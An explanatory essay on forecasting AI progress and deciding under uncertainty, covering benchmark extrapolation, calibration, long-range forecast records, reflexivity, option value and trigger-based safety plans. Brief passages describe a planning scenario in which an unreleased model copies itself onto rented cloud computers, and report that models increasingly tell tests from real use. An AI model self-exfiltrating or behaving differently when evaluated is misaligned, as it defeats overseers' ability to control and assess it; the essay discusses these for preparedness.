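One common mistake was to expect progress to return to an older, slower trend. Todd says that he, like Cotra, often chose a number about halfway between that trend and the faster one of 2024. This was reasonable in early 2025 because, as he says, it was unclear whether the faster progress would last.

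By April 2026, a forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year was harder to justify. To reach that from 1.5 hours, METR's time horizon would have to double about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. METR's estimate of the trend since 2023, a doubling every 129 days, gives 5.9 hours, almost exactly what Todd predicted.

Forecasters can also go wrong by treating every percentage point of a score as equally hard to gain. Todd says he used to make this mistake. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4%, when scores are low, as equal to one from 10% to 20% rather than one from 10% to 12%.

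A score can't keep doubling, because doubling 60% would take it past 100%. The odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, are a better measure. If the odds double every six months, a model that starts at 2% will score about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72% over the next three and a half years. Its score rises two points in the first six months and 17 in the sixth six-month period, although its odds double at the same rate throughout.

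But extrapolating odds can also mislead. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Extending the score in a straight line gives 34% for the end of 2025, while assuming its odds keep growing at the same percentage rate gives 77%. The actual score was 41%, much closer to the straight-line forecast. The analyst who reviewed the AI Digest survey for Epoch AI made a similar mistake in thinking 75% was a reasonable forecast. Much of the early rise came from a single model, o3, and a jump like that is hard to repeat every few months.

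The expert panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were lower than either method gives. The score had been rising by about 22 points a year, but the experts' medians imply gains of 12 points a year in 2026 and 2027 and less than seven a year after that. Even the straight-line method puts the score above 75% by the end of 2027, three years earlier than the experts expected.

The best explanation is that many experts saw the remaining problems as a barrier to further progress. Some wrote that the fastest progress was over. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever be good at complex mathematics, arguing that they copy patterns in language, while mathematics requires new concepts. Others accepted that AI could win olympiad medals but thought the Millennium Prize Problems needed a different kind of creativity.

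The same experts seem to have expected a sudden slowdown in software. They forecast that the time horizon would reach 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 but not eight hours until 2030. That is one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would take more than two years. Nothing in METR's past data suggests such a slowdown.

Hard problems can still slow progress, and forecasters who assume every benchmark will be solved quickly also make mistakes. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the maximum soon, because companies were training models to do well on it and scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the range. Their reasons were sensible, but their forecast was seven points too high.

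### Why the next forecast could be too high

Surveys of AI researchers show why it is risky to correct every new forecast for past underestimates. In 2016, researchers forecast dates for 32 milestones. When Alexander checked them about seven years later, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. A second group answered the same questions in 2022. About a year later, nine of the milestones had come early and none were late.

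Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years further into the future. Alexander suggests that people partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, regardless of the current date. That habit happened to produce good forecasts in 2016, but in 2022, when AI was about to improve quickly, the same habit produced forecasts that were much too late. ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones within about three months of the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

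The score of nine to zero also exaggerates the bias. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander checked. Any long-range forecast graded early has the same problem. Suppose a panel gives 2030 as its median date for ten milestones, and half of them happen before then. By 2026, two might have happened. Both would count as underestimates of progress, and nobody could yet identify an overestimate.

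This applies to several of the panel's best-known misses. AI has already beaten forecasts for 2030 on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but a forecast for 2030 that is too optimistic can't be proven wrong until then. Forecasts whose dates have passed, such as those in the AI Digest survey, are a fairer test, and they were more balanced.

The underestimates also share a cause, since most of them concern the same few companies and the same acceleration since 2024. Suppose ten forecasts will all be too low if AI speeds up, and there is a 50% chance that it does. Then there is a 50% chance that all ten will be too low. If each forecast independently had a 50% chance of being too low, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Ten underestimates in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem.

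Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his main ones by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. If a forecast already accounts for past surprises, adjusting it for them again counts the same evidence twice. But the panel's time horizon forecast shows that not everyone learns this quickly, so it helps to check how a forecaster reached a number before adjusting it.

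Finally, growth can slow. Internet traffic rose ninetyfold in 1995 and 1996. A forecaster who had underestimated that rise and then adopted the new rate would have predicted another ninetyfold rise by the end of 1998. Traffic grew about fourfold over the next two years, so the revised forecast would have been more than 20 times too high.

Past errors are a safer guide to the size of future errors than to their direction. In the AI Digest survey, revenue after one year was 1.9 times the median forecast. A forecaster can therefore give a range from half the median or lower to twice the median or higher, which also allows for a year in which growth stalls.

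## Whether long-range forecasters can show that they are calibrated

Forecasters who have been surprised before can widen all their ranges, but they still need many questions with known answers to show that the new ranges are wide enough. Very few such questions exist for ten-year forecasts about technology.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster publishes many 80% ranges, and a skeptic suspects that only 70% of them will contain the outcome. The number of independent, resolved questions needed to settle the argument is

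n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7))² ≈ 137.

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly failing a calibrated forecaster to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose true rate is 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates.

| Share of 80% ranges that really contain the outcome | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 527 |
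| 70% | 137 |
| 60% | 36 |
| 50% | 17 |

Severe overconfidence shows up fairly quickly, but mild overconfidence can go unnoticed for a whole career. A forecaster who answers ten independent ten-year questions every year from 2027 will reach 140 questions in 2040 and learn the last outcome in 2050.

Asking the same question every year adds little evidence about calibration. Ten-year forecasts of the Nasdaq made each year from 1986 to 2015 would give 30 results, but together they cover only four separate decades. Any two consecutive forecasts share nine of their ten years.

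### Why 40 AI questions may count as three

Questions about different things can overlap too. If r is the average correlation between results, meaning how strongly a hit on one question goes with a hit on another, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 40 questions and a correlation between them of r = 0.3, the effective sample size is 3.1. Adding questions barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3. Three independent 80% ranges that all contain the outcome are only weak evidence of calibration, because this would happen 51% of the time if such ranges contained the outcome 80% of the time, and 34% of the time if they contained it 70% of the time.

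The answers to questions about AI are correlated because most depend on how fast a few companies add computing power and improve their training methods. If a crash in 2028 cut spending on chips, forecasts for benchmarks, revenue and data-center capacity in 2036 would probably all be too high. If AI greatly sped up AI research, most would be too low.

The problem gets worse at longer horizons. Each measure has its own noise, such as from a faulty benchmark, but a forecaster can also misjudge the growth rate that all the measures share. As in Farmer and Lafond's formula, the variance from noise grows in proportion to time, and the variance from a misjudged growth rate grows with the square of time. The next table assumes that the misjudged growth rate causes a sixth of the variance after one year, and that errors follow a bell curve.

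| Forecast horizon | Share of error variance common to all questions | Correlation between hits | What 40 questions count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% | 0.02 | 24 |
| 3 years | 38% | 0.09 | 9 |
| 10 years | 67% | 0.30 | 3 |

Nobody has measured these correlations for AI, so the figures are only illustrative. But the direction of the effect should hold for any group of trends with a common cause.

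If questions in the same group are correlated at r = 0.3, a forecaster would need about 44 groups of 40 questions, each group driven by a different cause, to get 137 effective questions. The forecaster would have to cover vaccines, birth rates, fusion power and dozens of other subjects, and then assume that skill on those subjects carries over to AI.

### Old forecasts of new technology

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score long-range forecasts from past decades. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

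Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but still hard to check. Checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000 required guesswork, because the available sources had no figures for that year.

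More fundamentally, forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so there is usually nothing to compare with how often they were right. Muehlhauser also found few simple baselines, and no sign that the organizers of even the most prominent exercises had ever checked the results.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. A prediction counted as true if any country had the predicted system on sale, in use or fully tested. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensing, computing and communications scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armor.

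Kott and Perconti's study is good evidence that informed people can identify technologies worth developing, but it can't show whether their forecasts are calibrated. When a source wrote that a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed the forecast to a plain statement that the technology would exist. This made the forecasts easier to judge but removed the forecasters' uncertainty. They also didn't count important technologies that all five sources failed to predict.

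Dates are harder to forecast. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with that of Fye and colleagues, who found in 2013 that only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its date was right to within 30% of the horizon, so an event predicted for 20 years ahead had to happen between 14 and 26 years ahead. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. The studies differ in other ways too, but the 14% is probably the more relevant figure for duration forecasts, because they are about dates.

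### Probabilities from 1988 and 1997

The best long-range record of forecasts stated as probabilities comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

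The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts (lower is better). The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the frequency of events over the following 25 years, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always predict the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
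| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did well, giving on average a 72% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Across all three horizons, their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by only about four or five percentage points. These results are evidence against the view that nobody can forecast anything decades ahead. However, specialists in borders did no better than other educated people.

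But these forecasts still amount to far fewer than 137 independent questions. The participants gave hundreds of answers about nuclear weapons, but only India and Pakistan (in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India, so even these three events weren't independent. Eight of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, the former Soviet Union or the former Yugoslavia.

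Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects, such as borders, which change much more slowly than a technology boom, to give forecasters a fair chance. They acknowledge that the study was small and rushed, with participants spending about a minute on each country.

A single catastrophe could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists thought a nuclear war less likely than the other participants did, so they scored better when none happened. If one had broken out by 2007, their Brier score on those questions would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others.

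The study also tested whether participants' forecasts for different periods were consistent, which doesn't require waiting 25 years. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of an event in five years implies a 19% chance in ten years and 41% in 25. Most participants raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. The nuclear specialists, who were the most accurate, came closest to the correct increase.

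Anyone can apply this test to forecasts of the AI boom. Someone who gives a 20% chance that the boom will end within a year and a 30% chance that it will end within five is assuming that the yearly risk falls from 20% to about 3% after the first year. There could be a good reason for this, but the forecaster should be able to explain it. A forecaster who passes the test may still be poorly calibrated, since consistent forecasts can be wrong.

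### Whether short-range skill carries over

The usual argument for trusting someone's ten-year forecast is that their one-year forecasts have been good. Superforecasters have the best short-range records, but Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the project that identified them had horizons of only one to six months.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament on existential risks to test whether more accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so choosing the most accurate participants wouldn't have settled any of the disagreements about long-run risks.

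Short-range skill may still be useful at long range. Nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right, and accuracy on 38 partly related questions is a noisy measure of skill. The tournament's next batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, will test forecasts made about eight years ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues' data give some support to both sides. The nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other participants at both five and 25 years, so their skill on that subject lasted. But their knowledge made little difference to their estimate of the risk of nuclear war within 100 years, which averaged 40%, compared with 42% for the others.

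### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by summer 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters at short-range forecasting. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions.

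Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a more direct comparison in early 2026. A team of AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answered the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points on the site's scale (95% confidence interval −2.37 to 4.87), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

All of these questions resolved by May 2026, so the tournament couldn't test even a one-year forecast. AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but nobody can check a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed. A developer could keep a model unchanged for that long so that the same forecaster was tested throughout, but by then few people would want to rely on a 2026 model.

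A more promising approach is to train a model only on old text and test it on later events. Talkie's developers trained it on text from before 1931, then calculated how improbable later historical events were according to the model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as reporting that this improbability rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

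This could eventually give researchers decades of long-range forecasts to score without waiting. But how surprising a description is depends on its vocabulary as well as on the event, so surprise isn't the same as a stated probability. Researchers would also have to keep their knowledge of what happened from influencing which questions they choose. And the forecasts would all cover the same 20th-century history, so a world war or a depression would still affect many of the answers at once.

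### Changing the model or the wording

A forecaster's calibration record reflects a particular method and kind of question. It becomes less relevant if the forecaster changes either, and AI forecasters often change both.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used a model to forecast when an AI would outperform human programmers. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, put his own median date over a year later than the model's because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. By mid-2026 the group had added two new methods and was forecasting a slightly different milestone, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's dates moved slightly earlier in that update.

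The group's preferred method starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20 times. The table keeps both fixed and changes only the estimate of the current speed-up.

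| Current speed-up | Basis | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward | 44 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 times | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |

The predicted date moves by more than two and a half years depending on how useful AI is to programmers now. Kokotajlo set the parameters for all three of the group's methods before calculating the results, and he was somewhat reassured that the methods gave similar dates. But he chose all the parameters himself, and each method extends recent growth at the same companies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

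The group also clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so differences between the old and new medians may partly reflect a change in the question. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to score, because if governments slow AI development and the predicted date passes, nobody can say whether the original forecast was right.

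Small differences in wording can also matter. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. A critic objected that people who expected less progress had no suitable answer. One of the researchers replied that the question asked only which scenario fit best, so "slow" also covered less progress than the scenario described. That is a reasonable defense, but the label could still have influenced what people considered slow.

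A second objection, which was harder to answer, was that the institute reported the answers as probabilities, although the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 51% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody does. The average of the possible vote shares is then 51%, but the most likely vote share is 100%. Both are sensible answers, but only 51% is the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its description of the results.

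In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later asked people directly for the probability of three similar scenarios. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. The expert panel had given slow progress 28% on average. The two surveys asked different people at different times, so the wording may not explain the difference.

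An earlier survey by the institute showed a much larger effect. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Extinction is an extreme case because people have little practice with tiny probabilities, but a number that depends so heavily on the format of the question can't be a calibrated probability.

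### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about a boom can also affect the boom, a problem called reflexivity. In the 1990s, investors who expected internet traffic to keep growing rapidly paid for far too much fiber. Chipmakers used Moore's law as a planning target, and their official roadmaps helped suppliers prepare equipment for the same date. AI companies that expect capability trends to continue buy the computing power that helps sustain those trends.

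Forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of their own forecast on the outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash next year if nobody predicts one, and each percentage point of predicted risk frightens lenders enough to add half a point. An analyst who announces 10% raises the true risk to 15%. The only accurate forecast is 20%, because announcing it adds ten points to the original ten.

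Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Suppose a dangerous AI accident has a 60% chance of happening, but governments will pass rules that cut the chance to 20% if a respected forecaster puts it above 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no number the forecaster publishes can be correct. A solution is to publish two forecasts, one with the rules and one without, but only one can be scored.

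Reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts, is a bigger problem for prominent long-range forecasts than for obscure short-range ones. Companies and governments have ten years to react to a ten-year forecast. Most forecasters can ignore this effect, but it is too large to ignore when an entire industry plans around the same trend line.

### Whether to give a probability at all

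Some economists think these problems are a reason not to give probabilities. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations where people can calculate a probability or estimate it from many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to have such cases. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, extended this argument in their 2020 book on radical uncertainty. They think that for many important decisions, people should work out what is going on and choose a plan that holds up in different futures, instead of inventing probabilities.

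Charles Manski objects more narrowly to what he calls "incredible certitude", such as official estimates that give a single figure for what a law will cost over ten years. He wants analysts to keep forecasting but to publish ranges that reflect how little their assumptions can support.

The main reply is that people have to act anyway. A company that spends $60 million on a building that will be worth $100 million if the boom lasts, and nothing otherwise, is betting that the chance is at least 60%, whether or not anyone says so. Writing the number down lets others question it and check the company's record later. A word such as "likely" can hide that one director means 55% and another 90%.

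Kay and King could answer that the company needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 60%. This is a good argument against false precision, and it supports Manski's use of ranges. But forecasters can almost always avoid being wrong by giving a range so wide that it provides almost no information, such as a 10% to 90% chance of a crash.

Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave probabilities for events 25 years ahead did much better than simple rules, which is evidence against the strongest form of the skeptical view. They also argue that ignoring good forecasters' records would require certainty that the past has become irrelevant. But they acknowledge the skeptics' worry that numbers can be falsely reassuring, and they accept that their own questions were relatively easy.

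*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, compares long-range tournament forecasts to opinion polls. The comparison seems right for many forecasts of AI in the 2030s. A poll of informed people is still useful, especially for finding out where they disagree, but its average is not a measured frequency.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is most useful when applied to each question separately. The chance that an industry's shares crash within two years of doubling is close to risk, because forecasters can count dozens of past run-ups, even though many of them happened together. The chance that AI research starts to speed itself up without limit is much closer to uncertainty, because it has never happened. A forecaster can still give a number for it, but should say that the number comes from judgment and how much it would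 change under other reasonable assumptions.

### Defensible claims at one, three and ten years

Forecasters can use their track record to show that they are calibrated on one-year forecasts. A forecaster could report that about 80% of their 80% ranges on AI benchmarks have contained the outcome, and state how many questions there were and which years they covered. The years matter because if 50 questions are all from 2025, the same surprises can affect many of them. A good record on one kind of question doesn't show calibration on another. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, were well calibrated on benchmarks but far too confident about revenue.

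Three-year forecasts have to rely more on a method's track record. Farmer and Lafond's error formula worked on other technologies, so a forecaster can say, "If AI is about as predictable as those technologies, there is an 80% chance that the outcome will fall in this range." The forecast needs that condition because none of those technologies improved as fast as AI. The evidence from past run-ups supports roughly even odds of a crash within two years, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 50% from 53%, so the forecaster should also round heavily.

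Some ten-year forecasts don't need a track record because they follow from arithmetic. For example, we can be almost certain that the four largest companies won't increase their capital expenditure by 60% every year until 2036, because the economy is too small. Forecasters can also show that their probabilities for different years are consistent, and explain which past cases they used.

A forecaster can't defend the claim that their ten-year probabilities about AI are calibrated. Gott's rule gives a four-year-old boom a 71% chance of ending within ten years, but someone who knows about the companies' spending and debts could reasonably say 60% or 85%. We should know by the end of 2036 whether the boom has ended, but that will be only one of the about 137 results needed to tell a calibrated forecaster from a mildly overconfident one.

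## Deciding what to do when the timing is uncertain

Governments, companies and investors have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can check a ten-year forecast. It is largely true that nobody knows when AI will become dangerous or when the boom will end, but this is not in itself a reason to put off acting, as many people argue it is. Someone who waits is also relying on a guess about timing, because they assume they will still be able to act before either happens.

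### The cost of waiting three years

Suppose a government can build a safeguard, such as backup systems that would keep hospitals running through an AI-driven cyberattack. It costs 1 unit, takes three years to build, and would prevent a loss of 20 units. The safeguard will be ready in year 3 if the government starts now, or in year 6 if it first waits three years to see what happens.

Waiting does harm only if the attack comes between years 3 and 6. Before year 3 the safeguard would be late either way, and after year 6 it would be ready either way. If the chance of an attack between those years is 25%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.25 × 20 = 5. Waiting can save at most 1, and only if the government learns in the meantime that it will never need the safeguard. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 0.4, and waiting may be right.

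The government only needs to know whether the chance of the first attack coming between years 3 and 6 is above 5%, the break-even point. Forecasters who disagree widely about the date can still agree on this. If the yearly risk of an attack is constant at 20%, the chance is 25%, and it is above 5% for any constant yearly risk from about 2% to about 60%. The median time until an attack is 34 years at the low end of that range and nine months at the high end, and the government should start now in both cases.

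A government might also wait because it expects a stock-market crash to slow AI down. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a crash, roughly the rate after past run-ups of 100%, and that a crash would remove any risk of an attack in those three years. The chance of an attack would then fall from 25% to 12.5%, still well above 5%.

The result depends heavily on how long the safeguard takes to build. If it took a month, the government could wait for a clear warning and still be ready in time.

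### When harm grows faster than its cause

Uncertainty can also raise the expected loss, as the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued about climate change in 2014. Each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before, so warming above the expected level adds more damage than an equal shortfall avoids.

In the economist William Nordhaus's models, damage grows roughly with the square of the temperature increase, so three degrees of warming would cause 9 units of damage. If warming is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average is still three degrees, but the expected damage is 11.25 units, or 25% more. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) recounts the economist Martin Weitzman's objection that Nordhaus's formula gives implausibly little damage at high temperatures. Weitzman added a much steeper term, so that six degrees would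 destroy half of economic output. If damage grew with the sixth power of warming, the same uncertainty would make the expected damage 5.7 times the damage at exactly three degrees.

Something similar applies to dates, because being late often does much more harm than being early. Suppose a safeguard will be ready in five years. If the danger is certain to arrive in six years, the safeguard will be ready in time. If the danger is equally likely to arrive in three, six or nine years, the average is still six, but there is a one-in-three chance of two unprotected years.

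The argument works only if losses accelerate. A company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once that money is gone, a worse disaster costs them nothing more. Nobody has measured how the harm from AI grows with its capabilities, so we can't calculate how much the uncertainty adds to the expected harm.

Uncertainty is also a reason to do research. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) models a climate that may pass a tipping point. Greater uncertainty about the damage after that point raises the cost of each extra tonne of carbon. Scientists who narrowed the uncertainty would lower that cost, and they could use the model to identify which studies would be most valuable.

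### The best case for waiting

In economics, option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth postponing an irreversible project, such as flooding a valley for a dam, even if the project looks worthwhile on average. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 book.

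Suppose a company can spend $60 million on a data center that will be worth $100 million if the AI boom lasts and nothing otherwise. It thinks the boom has a 70% chance of lasting, so building now has an expected profit of 0.7 × 100 − 60 = $10 million. If it waits a year, it will know whether the boom has lasted, but opening late would cut the data center's value to $90 million. It would build only if the boom had lasted, so waiting has an expected profit of 0.7 × (90 − 60) = $21 million. The company should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

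If the company could sell the building for $50 million after a bust, its expected profit from building now would rise to $25 million, and it should start at once. Waiting is therefore most valuable when an action is hard to undo and new information is likely to arrive soon. It is much less valuable when the delay is also hard to undo, for example because a rival will buy the only site with a power connection in the meantime.

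In AI policy, option value can favor either waiting or acting early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once they publish them, which is a reason to delay publication. Governments can repeal laws, but the report warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Waiting may also allow permanent harm from an attack that a safeguard would have stopped.

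A government that waits also has to gather information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors policies that generate evidence, such as making companies disclose more, giving outside researchers access to models, and collecting reports of harmful incidents. A government that waits without doing any of this may know little more in three years than it does now.

*When to Bite the Bullet?* (2013) shows how long a delay this reasoning can support. It treats action on climate change like a financial option and calculates when acting would minimize the expected total damage. Under its assumptions, the best plan is to wait until warming causes about $10 billion of damage a year, which is expected to take 122 years. Even never acting would be better than acting immediately. But the paper concludes that waiting that long is too risky, because there is a 10% chance that the total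 damage would be at least twice the expected amount. The average is a less reliable guide for climate policy than for an investor, who can spread the risk over many small bets.

### Uncertainty as an excuse for any precaution

People can also make the opposite mistake and use uncertainty to justify any precaution. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues more carefully that people who distrust the models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty raises the chance of ruin, but that this matters mainly where extreme outcomes are fairly common. Elsewhere, greater uncertainty might raise the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is still too small to worry about.

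This is a good argument when ruin is a realistic possibility, but people can imagine almost anything leading to ruin, including the precaution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Regulations create risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step would also forbid the regulations.

Delaying AI could lead to avoidable deaths. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants AI to advance more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

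Greater uncertainty about a date can weaken the case for acting now. Suppose a cyberattack is certain to come within 12 years and is equally likely at any time in that period. The chance that it comes between years 3 and 6 is 25%. If the period is 60 years instead, the chance falls to 5%, and if it is 150 years, the chance falls to 2%.

Saying "we can't rule it out" also doesn't help a government choose between precautions. If officials have a budget of 10 and can think of 100 safeguards that cost 1 each, they need at least a rough idea of which dangers are more likely.

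### Triggers instead of dates

Many safety plans require action when a measurement reaches a set level, rather than on a set date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits the researcher Holden Karnofsky with formalizing these "if-then commitments". If a model has a given dangerous capability, its developer must have specified protections in place. People can agree on the rule even if they disagree about whether the danger is close. Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025.

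Some governments use the amount of computation used in training as the trigger. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and an American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the amount before they start training, so the rule is easy to apply, but a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use 20,000 times the EU threshold.

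Planners who use a trigger don't have to predict when AI will reach it, but they need to know how fast AI is improving. Suppose models become dangerous when their task time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year. The table shows the longest horizon at which planners can start work on a protection and still have it ready in time.

| Time needed to prepare | Horizon doubles every seven months | Horizon doubles every four months |
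|---|---|---|
| Three years | 57 hours | 4 hours |
| One year | 610 hours | 250 hours |
| Four months | 1,350 hours | 1,000 hours |

METR's estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours in February 2026. That was past the trigger for a protection that takes three years to put in place if the faster trend continues, but still some way below it if growth returns to the slower trend. For a protection that takes four months, the two trends give similar triggers. Governments can therefore rely less on forecasts if they do the slow parts of the work in advance.

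Officials can prepare for an AI crisis without a view on when it might happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which officials imagine that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers tomorrow. They can then work out who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency would have the legal power to order a shutdown.

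Triggers have other weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers set very different thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability. Companies can also abandon their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may lose ground without making the world much safer.

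### Starting small and spreading the work

A government can also commit in stages. Suppose the chance of a cyberattack between years 3 and 6 is only 2%. A warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing within a year. If it appears, the chance of an attack rises to 20%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to zero. The first year of work on the safeguard costs 0.1 and the rest costs 0.9.

| Plan | Expected spending | Expected loss | Total |
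|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole safeguard now | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Do nothing for three years | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Start only if the sign appears | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Do the first year's work now, and continue if the sign appears | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

A 2% chance of the danger is too low to justify the whole safeguard, but it justifies spending a tenth of the cost if the warning is reliable. If the warning came before only half of the attacks, the staged plan's total would rise to about 0.35, only slightly better than doing nothing.

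Research groups face a similar choice when they don't know whether dangerous AI is two years away or fifteen. Some work, such as better monitoring of existing models, produces results quickly, while other work, such as training new researchers, takes years. Suppose each kind is useful only if its timeline turns out to be right. Suppose also that each has diminishing returns, with results growing with the square root of staff, so that half the staff can achieve about 71% of what the full staff could. A group that splits its staff evenly then achieves about 71% of the maximum whichever timeline is right. A group that puts everyone on one timeline achieves either everything or nothing, so it would have to be more than about 71% sure of that timeline to do better on average.

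An uneven split can be even better if one timeline is more likely. But if the staff are much less productive in small teams, the group may do better to prepare for one timeline and leave the other to someone else.

### Stress tests for an AI crash

Central banks can prepare for an AI crash without predicting when it will come. In a stress test, regulators describe a severe recession and estimate how much each bank would lose. The US Federal Reserve's 2025 test assumed that share prices would fall by half and unemployment would reach 10%. If those losses would leave a bank with too little capital (the money that absorbs its losses), regulators can make it hold more.

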